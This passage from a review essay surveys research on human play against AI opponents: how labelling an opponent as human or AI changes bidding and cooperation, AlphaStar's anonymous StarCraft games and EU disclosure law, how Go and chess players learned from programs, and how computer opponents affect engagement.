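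Ferraz and Houf registered their main outcome, the average price in each pair, before the experiment, along with their plan to compare medians. They also registered measures of whether both players finished ahead and whether players kept bidding when behind. Their analyses of individual rounds, bidding style, reaction times and beliefs are exploratory, meaning they did not commit to them in advance. With so many possible comparisons, some of these findings may be flukes.

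In the most interesting exploratory finding, people who read that they might face a human raised their own bid while already ahead 0.6 more times per round, and people who read about an optimising machine did so 0.7 fewer times. These raises were never required and lost the player 5 points each, yet they accounted for about half of what a typical participant added to the price. Neither description detectably changed how often people answered an opponent's bid. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a possible human opponent makes players more competitive, while competing against an optimising machine looks futile, but their data can't confirm this.

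People also raised while ahead far more often against the agents, but they may simply have learned to do this because it was the only way to win. The agents never conceded when they were only one step of 5 points behind, so a participant had to raise twice in a row to beat them.

Ferraz and Houf assigned descriptions to whole sessions instead of to individuals, which weakens the experiment. The session that promised a human opponent came first, and every session that mentioned an optimising AI took place in the last block, in the second half of March, so something else about those dates could have affected the bidding. The last block also included people who faced the same agent after reading other descriptions, which reduces this worry but does not remove it. The model also assumes that a guaranteed human opponent and an even chance of one have the same effect, which may be too simple.

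### Cooperation with a known machine

Earlier experiments mostly used games in which both players can gain by cooperating. In such games, it is easy to understand why telling people whether their opponent is a person or a program would affect how they play, because they may feel differently about hurting a person than a program.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played with another person and half with S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes longer defection. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, so they could test all four combinations of actual and supposed partner, including those Ferraz and Houf had to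 leave untested.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with a human. The bot's advantage came from keeping cooperation steady, while cooperation between people declined. But participants who believed they were playing a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not they were right, which was enough to cancel the bot's advantage once people knew what it was. What participants were told made no significant difference in the first round, but from the second round on, those who believed they had a human partner cooperated more, whatever that partner had done so far.

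To try to fix this, the researchers told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human. The message made essentially no difference.

S++ learns during play, so part of this information effect comes from changes in the bot's own behavior. S++ keeps an estimate of the payoff it can achieve, which starts at 3, the reward for mutual cooperation. When people cooperate less, the estimate falls, and the program becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The estimate fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, because they cooperated less. By the fiftieth round, S++ was therefore playing somewhat differently against the two groups.

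In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) gave S++ the ability to send and interpret simple messages, such as "Let's cooperate", and called the result S#. In their final study, 66 people played three repeated games through a screen that hid whether their partner was a person or a program. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. S# usually did what it said it would do, while many people broke promises or abandoned an arrangement that was working. The study measures an opponent effect, because players had the same lack of information about human and machine partners. It does not show how well S# would do if people knew it was a program.

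### Why people treat a machine worse

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they feel free to take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested these explanations in games that each person played only once. They told some participants that their partner was an AI whose developers wanted it to reason like a human, and the AI did imitate people's choices. They also asked participants to predict what their partner would do.

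In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. In Chicken, each player does best by defecting against a cooperator, but both get nothing if both defect.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
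|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Players expected about as much cooperation from AIs as from humans, so distrust doesn't explain the results. The second player in the trust game chooses after the partner has already cooperated, so they have nothing left to predict. The partner's move is the same in both groups, yet cooperation falls from 75% with a human partner to 34% with an AI, so the drop comes from what players were told about their partner.

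In the stag hunt, a player who expects their partner to cooperate can finish ahead of them by defecting, but earns fewer points than by cooperating. People cooperated slightly less with AIs in this game, but the difference was not statistically significant. They seem to have taken advantage of machines mainly to earn more, rather than to beat them.

This behaviour varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, who cooperated as much with AIs as with humans. People in the United States had felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines, whereas people in Japan felt much the same about exploiting either.

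Who receives the machine's winnings can also matter. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found that concern for a machine's payoff mostly disappeared when no person would receive it. Players told only that they are playing an AI don't learn whether its winnings go to its owner or to nobody. A poker bot's winnings go to someone, but no money changes hands in a friendly game of Go.

It is not obvious why the word "bot" reduced cooperation in 2019 but "an AI" had no clear effect on bidding in 2026. The auction offers fewer chances to be kind, so people may have had less generosity to withdraw. Or many of the later participants may have suspected an AI anyway and learned little from the label. Most of these cooperation results also have no direct counterpart in chess or poker, where players don't expect an opponent to share the win.

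### Can players tell for themselves?

After the auction, Ferraz and Houf paid participants 15 pence for correctly guessing whether they had faced a human or an AI. About 90% of those who had faced an agent guessed correctly, but this doesn't show that people are good at recognising machines, because 67% of those who had faced a human also guessed AI. Even among people who had read, truthfully, that their opponent was human, 61% guessed AI.

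The 90% is also less impressive because 324 of the 671 people who faced an agent had read a description that mentioned only AI opponents. If all 324 believed it, the remaining 347 guessed correctly about 81% of the time. Among people who faced a human but had not been told they definitely would, about 74% guessed AI. Participants who had to rely partly on their opponent's play may therefore have been only slightly more accurate than if they had guessed "AI" every time.

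People guessed whether their opponent was human only after the last round, so their guesses don't show what they believed while bidding. But the guesses suggest that a description can affect someone who doesn't fully believe it. Telling people that their opponent was human raised prices, even though most of them ended up suspecting a machine.

In faster games, people may miss differences in how an agent plays. Patil, Rigoli and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Sensitivity to an Artificial Co-Actor in Competitive 2D Pong*, compared how people played Pong against a human expert and against an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent moved differently from the expert, but participants were not sensitive to this. They changed their own play only as much as the different game positions required. Crandall and colleagues likewise found no detectable difference between how often people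 judged S# to be human and how often they judged other humans to be human.

In *Human-like AI in Strategy Games*, van Ham (2025) built agents for a small strategy game and compared their style with that of people, using measures such as aggressiveness and exploration. Agents with a more human style didn't necessarily seem more human to players, who judged them more by whether they seemed intelligent and fair. Players using these criteria could mistake a person who plays badly for a program, or a clever program for a person.

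### AlphaStar's anonymous games

In July 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar in the ordinary competitive games of StarCraft II in Europe. Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explains that players could press a button to opt in to the chance of facing AlphaStar, and could change their minds at any time. Nobody would learn which matches it was playing. A win or loss counted towards a player's rating as usual. AlphaStar didn't learn from these games.

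Blizzard, which makes StarCraft II, said AlphaStar played anonymously because DeepMind wanted to test it against people using their normal mix of strategies. Players who recognised it might have tried odd tactics that they would never risk against a person, and the researchers wanted to measure the agent's strength without that effect.

The researchers only partly succeeded in hiding AlphaStar's identity from its opponents. After 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. In replays, they saw actions that would be extremely difficult for a human. DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly. Vice reports that the researchers also withdrew the version of AlphaStar that players had identified. The final version won 61 of 90 games against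 high-ranking players and, according to Google DeepMind (2019), ranked above 99.8% of active players.

The players identified AlphaStar by studying account records and recordings at leisure. This is much easier than identifying an opponent during a match, but it requires players to share what they find. Most games provide less evidence, and a studio that wanted to hide its bots could vary their schedules from the start.

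Everyone who opted in to the matches still knew that any opponent might be AlphaStar, much like the people in the auction who read "human or AI". That suspicion could also affect their games against other people. For example, a volunteer might try a strange opening to test whether an opponent was a machine. A human opponent would then face different play because of the announcement, even though AlphaStar wasn't in the game.

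### The case for telling players, and an objection

Players can often use information about their opponent. Someone facing extortion, for example, needs to know whether the opponent might offer a fairer deal. A poker player who knows that an opponent never adapts can use a few low-stakes hands to look for its habits. A beginner who loses ten games to an agent without being told it is a machine may misjudge how she compares with other people.

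Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also make a moral argument that the people who deal with machines must decide whether machines may hide what they are, because concealment without their consent would violate their autonomy and dignity. An individual player can't give permission at the time, because asking for it would reveal the machine, so people would have to agree on a general rule beforehand. Whether such agreement would make concealment acceptable is a separate moral question. In an interview with Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt said he favoured a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Even the narrower right would apply to a poker site that uses bots in real-money games.

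The objection is that a label can itself change how people play. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less when they were told their opponent was a bot. This was bad for them as well, since people who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding a machine's identity to holding orchestra auditions behind a screen so that prejudice doesn't affect the decision. They recognise that the comparison is imperfect, because the screen protects musicians from unfair treatment and a program has no such claim to fairness.

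The auction also raises the problem that two true descriptions of an opponent can lead to different behaviour. "An AI" and "an AI trained to play optimally" could both describe the same agent, but only the second clearly lowered prices. An auction site that profits from high bids would therefore have a reason to use the vaguer description, or to emphasise that the opponent might be a human, while a site that wanted to protect its customers would have a reason to use the more specific one.

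This is a good argument for choosing the wording carefully, but a weak one for saying nothing. Players who are told nothing still guess what they are facing, and in the auction most of them guessed AI, including most of those who had faced a human. A studio could randomly assign players to see one of several accurate labels, then use the label that changes their play least. It could also disclose strategically useful facts, such as whether the agent learns from its opponents, although that wording would need testing too.

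### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. The provider is normally the company that developed the system and put it on the market. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious in the circumstances to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". As Ferraz and Houf point out, the law doesn't specify what else people should be told about the system. Telling players "You are playing an AI" would apparently be enough, even though a fuller description might change how they play.

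The original text made Article 50 apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duty to inform in Article 50(1) is separate from those duties, so it appears to have kept its original date.

Article 50(1) is not limited to systems that talk. An agent that answers a person's moves on a board seems to interact with that person directly, so the disclosure duty plausibly covers trained opponents in online games. The exception for obvious cases should apply if someone chooses "play against the computer" from a menu. It is much harder to argue that an opponent is obviously an AI if it has an ordinary username and appears in a queue for matches between people.

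The guesses in the auction show why a studio claiming that experienced players can recognise its bots needs evidence from matches against humans too. Players who suspect everyone will correctly identify nearly all the bots, even if they can't tell bots from people. Even a player who does recognise a bot may respond to a label, which is why Ferraz and Houf reject the idea that an explicit description is redundant when people can work out what their opponent is.

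The duty also covers only what the Act counts as an AI system. A hand-written bot may fall outside that definition, as the Commission's chess example suggests. Unlabelled bots such as those in PUBG could then escape Article 50(1) if they only follow fixed rules, while a trained agent would not, even if its play looked identical to the people facing it.

Blizzard told volunteers in AlphaStar's trial that they might meet an AI, but not which matches were against one. The trial took place years before the EU AI Act existed, and it would be a difficult case today. Article 50(1) is most naturally read to mean that people should know they are interacting with an AI, and a warning about a possible opponent gives them less than that. Yet identifying AlphaStar in each match would have defeated the purpose of a test in which people played as they normally do.

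## Lasting changes in how people play

Players can carry what they learn from a program into later games, as backgammon players did in the 1990s. Someone who opens with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 has to find a use for the 1. Experts usually "slotted", leaving a single piece on a valuable point in the hope that the opponent wouldn't hit it. TD-Gammon, a program trained by playing against itself, more often "split" the two pieces furthest from home by moving one of them. Its developer, Gerald Tesauro, reported that experts examined the idea and splitting then largely replaced slotting in tournaments.

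After losing to AlphaGo, the European Go champion Fan Hui advised DeepMind and played the program many more times. Within months he had reportedly climbed from about 630th in the world rankings to the 300s. This at most suggests that playing AlphaGo improved his game, since he is only one player and was also thinking about Go with unusual intensity.

Fan Hui learned partly by playing against AlphaGo. Most of the backgammon players who began splitting their back checkers had probably never played TD-Gammon, and got the idea from analysis or from other people's games. Players can also watch a program's games, or study with it by asking it to judge positions and suggest moves. What they learn this way affects how they play against other opponents. Most of the research is about studying with a program.

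### Learning by playing

The clearest evidence on playing against machines comes from older chess computers, which were rule-based. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of these computers by Gaessler and Piezunka. Players in Western Europe could get them from 1977 but Soviet players only from 1989, so the researchers could compare people with and without access in the same years. The computers helped weaker players who had few chances to train with other people. Because the computers were still worse than the best humans, they served more as practice partners than as teachers.

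The evidence on how playing against trained agents changes people's play is mostly anecdotal. One chess player, for example, reported becoming alert to stalemate tricks after about 1,400 games against the Leela odds bots.

### Watching AlphaGo, then studying with other programs

Go professionals could watch a superhuman program play before they could study with one. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) uses this delay to compare the two kinds of exposure. From March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, professionals could see its moves. From October 2017, open-source programs such as Leela Zero also showed them each player's estimated chance of winning and how the game might continue after other moves.

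The researchers measured the quality of each human move by

gap = V(program's move) − V(human's move)

where V is a strong program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. If the program's choice leaves the player with a 60% chance and the human's choice leaves 57%, the gap is 3 percentage points. A player who finds the program's move has a gap of zero.

This gap averaged about 3.5 points across 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. Players improved meaningfully after the open-source programs arrived, but not after AlphaGo's victory alone. This makes sense because a surprising move is hard to learn from if nobody can check what would happen after a different reply.

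However, the dates don't perfectly separate watching from studying. An earlier program called Leela had been public since February 2017, so some professionals may already have been studying with it during the supposed watching-only period. They also had fewer superhuman games to watch then, and new ideas take time to learn. The result suggests that studying works better than watching, but it doesn't show that watching has no effect.

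### Better moves in professional Go

Choi and colleagues measured a similar gap before and after the release of Leela. Before the release, professional players' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best choice. Afterward, the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players also chose the program's top suggestion more often, as we would expect if they were learning from it. They made fewer errors of 10 points or more, and their worst mistakes became smaller.

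Exposure here means that a program was publicly available for players to study with. The researchers knew when professionals could use Leela, but not how much each of them used it. Professional rules ban such programs during matches, so if players obeyed the rules, the comparison reflects what they had learned rather than live assistance.

The data cover 749,190 moves from 24,973 games between 2015 and 2019, or 30 moves per game. Professional games usually last over 200 moves, so the 30% improvement applies to only a small part of each game. The improvement was strongest in the early stages, where the same positions come up often enough for players to prepare.

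Younger players improved more, perhaps because they were more willing or able to use the programs. Less skilled professionals also gained more than the best ones, who presumably had fewer mistakes to correct. The average professional didn't necessarily win more often, because two players who improve equally have the same chance of beating each other as before.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision, then compared the estimated chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after KataGo's choice. The smaller the difference, the higher the move scored on their Decision Quality Index.

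Scores rose comparatively little from 1950 until 2016, then rose sharply. The arrival of stronger players can't explain this trend by itself, because the researchers compared each player's median score across years. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of watching AlphaGo's matches from that of studying with public programs, because the matches and the programs' release both fell within 2016–2017, the period the researchers treat as the turning point.

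### How useful were the new moves?

Shin and colleagues also measured the novelty of each game's opening. They found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their database had played before, then subtracted that move's number from 60, the last move they examined. A game scored 50 if its first new sequence came at move 10, and 40 if it came at move 20.

This novelty score tends to fall over time because every new game adds to the stock of known sequences. It jumped after 2016, which means players were leaving known sequences earlier. The score can count a game as novel just because familiar moves came in a new order, but a second measure of novelty also rose.

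To find out whether these new moves were any good, the researchers compared them with other moves by the same players at the same stage of the game. Their estimates imply the following quality scores, with an ordinary move from before the superhuman programs set to zero:

| Kind of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Any other move | 0 | +0.60 |

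New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves. Afterwards they were only about 0.09 points worse, so players lost much less by leaving known sequences.

The paper suggests that novelty may have improved people's decisions, but these numbers only weakly support that idea. The researchers examined up to 60 moves per game, of which at most one was the first new move. The extra improvement in new moves therefore adds only about 0.01 points to the average, while other moves improved by 0.60. Novelty could still have helped indirectly, for example if people who questioned old openings also thought more carefully about the moves that followed. But it is equally possible that players tried new moves because they had become better at judging them.

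### Did players just memorise the answers?

A player could improve by learning a program's favourite openings by heart, without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

They first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves still improved after 2016, although players couldn't have produced them by copying KataGo exactly. But professionals studied with various programs, so this test would miscount a move memorised from Leela Zero as the player's own if KataGo preferred a different move.

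The researchers also found that the quality of play rose in moves 21 to 50, as well as in the opening. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any sequence in the database, so players usually faced positions that nobody had seen before. This is the most convincing test, since nobody can memorise the answer to every position that might arise by then. Players might still remember a local pattern in one corner and reuse it, which is close to what most people would call learning.

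Another test used moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommended sequence. These replies also improved, but a good reply may still come from memory, because someone preparing with a program can easily look up the best answer to a common mistake.

Novelty also rose among new moves that KataGo wouldn't have chosen. These results make it unlikely that players only copied moves, but memorization probably explains part of the improvement in openings.

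### How novelty can rise while diversity falls

New moves don't necessarily make a game more varied. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) explain that novelty is how a single item differs from what came before it, while diversity is how the items in a set differ from one another.

Suppose that five of ten players always use opening A and the other five always use opening B. A program then recommends opening C, which nobody has played before. Nine players switch to C, and the tenth plays A. Novelty has gone up, because nine of the ten are using a new opening.

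To measure diversity, pick a player at random, then pick again from all ten. Before the change, the chance that the two picks use different openings is

1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50

and afterwards it is

1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18.

If everyone plays the same way the following year, C is no longer new, so novelty falls back to zero, but diversity stays at 0.18. A brief increase in new moves can therefore leave a lasting reduction in variety.

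### Fewer patterns in the corners

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found something like this in nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. They studied *joseki*, the standard sequences that players use in the corners early in the game, and defined each one as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. A good joseki gives both players a roughly equal result, and professionals had refined them over many generations.

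After Leela's release, the previously popular patterns quickly fell out of favour. The pattern that became most popular had almost never appeared before, but soon made up 18.7% of all patterns. The combined share of the four most common patterns, which had been 8–13% for about 15 years, rose to as much as 37%.

The researchers also added up the squared shares of all the patterns, as in the example above. This sum is the chance that two randomly chosen patterns are the same, and it rose from about 0.005 (1 in 200) to 0.05 (1 in 20). Professionals became much more alike in how they played the corners, though two randomly chosen patterns still differ 95% of the time.

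The best players changed most. By 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those initiated by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those initiated by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because top players understand the programs' ideas better and have few stronger human teachers. This is compatible with the earlier finding that weaker professionals improved more. A strong player may adopt a new pattern quickly but gain little from it because the old one wasn't much worse.

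Professionals now spend less of their clock time on these patterns and more on later positions, which they can't prepare. This fits with their practice of working out openings with a program before the match. They used to prepare more by studying top players' games and discussing positions in groups. According to Shin, Kim and Kim, programs now do much of the tutoring.

### Was Go already becoming less varied?

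In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, the anthropologist Beheim (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the programs' importance. He examined 118,348 games that people played against each other from 1600 to 2024, and focused on the first two moves, which largely determine which family of openings a game belongs to.

Beheim measured diversity as the effective number of openings,

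D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of games that use opening i. If two openings are equally common, D is 2. In the example with ten players, D falls from 2 to about 1.4 when nine of them adopt C. Players in the full collection used 256 different pairs of first moves, but most were so rare that D was only 11.1.

Diversity in these first moves peaked in the early 20th century, when young professionals tried many radical openings, and rose again in the 1970s and 1980s. It then fell to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. Openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no major new family of openings appeared.

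Beheim points to a different explanation for the long decline. Professionals used to belong to many small communities, which could develop their own ideas. Travel and the internet helped merge these communities into a few large ones, where players settle on the same favourites more quickly. A single respected player can also strongly influence what others play. In 1996 Go Seigen criticised one reply in a popular opening, and it vanished from professional games shortly afterwards, even though it had been winning at a reasonable rate.

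Beheim's results and those of Choi and colleagues can both be right, because they describe different parts of the game. Two players may start with the same first moves as their predecessors and then follow a new sequence in the corner. His maps of the first seven moves support this. One popular family of openings branched into many continuations during the internet era, then narrowed again after superhuman programs arrived.

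The first two moves became less varied before AlphaGo, so the programs can't have caused that decline. But the corner patterns stayed about equally concentrated for 15 years and then changed abruptly, which is hard to explain by a gradual merging of communities. The programs probably started the change in corner patterns, although the merged communities may have helped the new patterns spread.

Beheim also suggests that the programs changed professionals' first moves so little because earlier players had already found good openings. Programs that trained without human games still chose openings from the families people already used.

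### Studying and variety in online chess

Professional Go players have strong reasons to study well. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) looked at how ordinary players use a program, following 52,251 players on the chess website Lichess. All of them had played against clearly labelled bots, but the study measures the effect of using a strong program, Stockfish, to analyse a game afterwards, so it can't show what people learned from playing the bots.

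Players were more likely to ask for analysis after a win (21%) than after a loss (11%). In a simple comparison, analysing losses was associated with slightly better play later, and analysing wins with slightly worse play. When Riedl and Bogert tried to correct for motivation, they found no average effect from either. They conclude that keen players would have improved anyway.

That correction isn't fully convincing. It relies partly on whether someone had ever used the analysis feature, which the researchers treat as a sign that the person knew about it. But keen players are also more likely to find and try a feature, so the correction may not separate learning from motivation. The study also follows each person only up to their fiftieth game against a bot, which took an average of 53 days for those who got that far. Professionals who study with a program every day for years could easily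 benefit more.

Riedl and Bogert then examined whether analysis makes openings less varied. They compared openings across the site before and after 42 updates, 24 of which involved the analysis feature. In the 15 days after an update to the analysis feature, the diversity of openings was 0.14 standard deviations lower than in the 15 days before. It was 0.19 standard deviations higher after the other 18 updates and didn't clearly change around randomly chosen dates.

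This is a better design than a single before-and-after comparison, because any effect that all updates share should appear in both groups. The evidence is still fairly weak. The decline after analysis updates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), although it was larger over 30 days. The researchers classified an update as relevant if its release notes contained the word "analysis", which doesn't show whether more people used the feature afterwards. Surprisingly, updates unrelated to analysis changed people's openings even more.

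The data on individual players are consistent with this, since those who had requested more analysis were more likely to repeat a recent opening. This could be because the program recommends the opening, or because players working on an opening want both to practise it and to check the results.

### More complicated positions

Professionals may also have changed how they play after the opening. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call "strategic tension", which is how strongly the fights on a board depend on one another.

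Their method treats each group of connected stones, and each area that both players might still win, as a point in a network. KataGo predicts which player will own each part of the board. The researchers repeatedly add a stone at random and check which groups' predictions shift together. Those groups get strong links in the network. Nearby groups also get stronger links than distant ones.

The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, and it increases when many parts of the network affect one another. If two groups have a link of strength w and nothing else on the board matters, the tension is w. Adding a second, separate pair with the same link doesn't change the tension, because a player can deal with each pair in turn. If three groups all have links of strength w with one another, the tension rises to 2w.

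Professional games from 2016 to 2026 had higher tension than games from 2000 to 2015, and their tension was close to that of Leela Zero's games. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that AI has helped people handle more complicated positions. But they compare periods and don't measure whether anyone watched a program play or studied with one.

The timing weakens their explanation, because tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008, well before AlphaGo. The researchers note that the rise coincided with progress in earlier Go programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were still much weaker than professionals, so the best players had little apparent reason to copy them. Something else probably started the rise, though superhuman programs may have added to it, since tension peaked between 2016 and 2019.

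Higher tension doesn't mean better play. Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, and random moves produce even more. Playing well depends on managing the complications. Humans still make mistakes more often as fights accumulate, so professionals may now accept more difficult positions without having fully learned to handle them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In the studies of Go, players had to work out for themselves what they could learn from a program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to chess grandmasters. This influence was designed, and the grandmasters studied selected positions and AlphaZero's solutions rather than playing against it.

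The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers the network computes as it processes a position. They looked for directions associated with a plan over several moves and preferred those that used as few of these numbers as possible.

Many of these directions would be useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them. They tested whether a concept was teachable by checking if another AI agent that lacked it could learn it and use it to choose better moves. To find new concepts, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and kept the concepts that contained information specific to AlphaZero's games.

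They then found positions that illustrated each remaining concept. In one, most players would capture with a rook to continue an attack on one side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back so that its pieces can regroup on the other side. This kind of regrouping is familiar, but it is surprising in a position where people would expect an attack.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve chess positions before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves. All four found more of its moves afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. This shows that people can learn at least some of a program's unfamiliar ideas.

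With only four participants, it is hard to say how well the method works in general. Some of the improvement could also have come from getting used to the puzzles, or from learning to expect strange answers. A second group that studied ordinary grandmaster games between the tests would help rule this out. Using an idea in a game is also harder than solving a puzzle, because players aren't told that the position contains one.

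### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Most findings about Go compare games from before and after strong programs became available, so other changes in those years could account for part of the difference.

There are good reasons to think the programs improved the quality of moves. Scores changed little for 66 years and rose soon after the programs appeared. Professionals' choices also became more like the programs' recommendations, and younger players, who were probably quicker to adopt the programs, improved most. An unrelated cause would have to explain all three patterns.

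Chess provides a rough comparison. According to Beheim, human skill rose noticeably after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, especially among young players in the early 2000s, but AlphaZero caused no clear disruption when it appeared two decades after Deep Blue. By then chess players already had very strong engines to study with. Go players had nothing similar before 2017, which would explain why their play changed more abruptly.

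Researchers use one strong Go program to score people who have trained with another. If both programs overrate the same moves, a player who adopts those moves will appear to improve. The programs are so much stronger than people that this can't explain much of the change, but it could exaggerate small gains in the opening, where several moves are almost equally good.

Cheating could also raise the scores. Shin, Kim and Kim tested their measure on a professional match in which a player had used a program, and it detected the cheating. They note that reports of cheating increased as more matches moved online during the pandemic. Cheating might therefore affect scores for 2020 and 2021, but not the improvement that Choi and colleagues found, because their data end in 2019.

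A stronger study would compare players who got access to a program at different times, as Gaessler and Piezunka did with chess computers. Researchers could also randomly assign amateurs to spend the same number of hours playing against a program, watching its games, studying with it or practising with people. Testing everyone against new human opponents months later would show which kind of exposure had a lasting effect.

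Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment outside board games that tested whether people keep a strategy discovered by a machine. The experimenters placed three agents trained by reinforcement learning in the first of several generations of participants. The agents used a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 in 600 people found alone. It spread to the human participants and survived through four further generations that contained only people. The participants weren't playing against the agents, but Go and chess players also copy their opponents' successful moves, so a program's idea could last in the same way among players who have never used the program.

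## Motivation, playing time and wellbeing

People can learn new ways to play from a program only if they keep playing, and a strong opponent may put them off before they do. To find out whether machine opponents motivate or discourage people, researchers first have to decide what to measure, and five possible measures are easy to confuse.

*Engagement* is how much and how often someone plays. *Performance* is how well they play, in absolute terms, such as lap time, or relative to opponents, such as finishing position. *Confidence*, which psychologists call self-efficacy, is their belief that they can succeed at the task. *Enjoyment* is how much they like the game while playing it. *Wellbeing* is how good their mood is or how well their life is going, by their own report or on a validated scale (a questionnaire researchers have checked against other evidence).

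Suppose a student starts racing against a learned agent until two o'clock every morning. She enjoys the races, plays more than she used to, and her laps get faster. But she still finishes last, so she concludes that she is a poor driver. She is also exhausted all day, and her mood gets worse. A studio that looked only at playing time would count her as a success, even though her confidence and wellbeing have fallen.

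In real experiments too, one measure can change while another does not. Williams's *The Social Facilitation of Performance, Engagement and Affect in a Complex Videogame* studied 97 Gulf Arab women who played a driving game. Human opponents increased their motivation and relative performance, but did not improve their absolute performance or affect their general hostility. Williams's "intrinsic engagement" is also a kind of motivation, which is different from hours played.

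### Learned opponents in a racing game

Two field studies published in 2026 measured what happened when studios introduced new computer opponents. Both used difference-in-differences. Suppose players who meet the new opponents go from 10 races a week to 12, while players who don't meet them go from 8 to 9. The first group's increase alone would suggest an effect of two races a week, but the second group also increased by one, perhaps because of a holiday. Subtracting the second group's increase from the first's gives an estimated effect of one race a week.

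The method accounts for the first group already playing more. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new opponents. Researchers can check whether the groups were changing in parallel beforehand and match players with similar histories, but they can't observe what would have happened without those opponents.

The first study compared the AI-powered opponents introduced in a multiplayer online racing game with rule-based ones. On average, the AI opponents led people to play less and perform worse.

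The researchers found that the new opponents made the game more competitive, which discouraged people from playing and held back their performance. The opponents also made the game more immersive, which had the opposite effect. Top Gear compares racing older computer opponents to racing a train, which may help explain why a learned driver would be more absorbing. But for the average player, the added competition apparently mattered more than the immersion.

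Highly skilled players and those who cared most about competing were more receptive to the AI opponents. People played most against AI opponents about as skilled as themselves, but performed best against weak ones. Results were best with an intermediate proportion of AI opponents.

The fall in performance is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it is relative. Someone who drives exactly as before will finish lower against faster rivals, even with the same lap times. The explanation based on competition and immersion is also less certain than the overall effect, because the same opponents changed both. A studio could separate them by slowing its learned drivers to the speed of the old ones. If people then played more than before, the studio would know that the quality of the driving attracted them and that the speed had put them off.

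A studio presumably doesn't introduce opponents to make its customers play less. If the agents' training didn't favour discouraging people either, this influence was incidental.

### Weak bots in PUBG

The second study examined an effect the developers wanted. In the shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds, dozens of players land on one map and try to survive the longest, alone or in teams of up to four. In 2020 the developers added bots to some matches because experienced opponents kept eliminating beginners early, and frustrated beginners were quitting.

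In *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu followed 3,798 players for 36 weeks between December 2019 and August 2020, and compared those who met bots with those who played only against people. According to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it*, players who met bots played 16.7% more games and spent 49.3% more time playing each week. They also played 8.8% more games with friends and spent 27.7% more time doing so.

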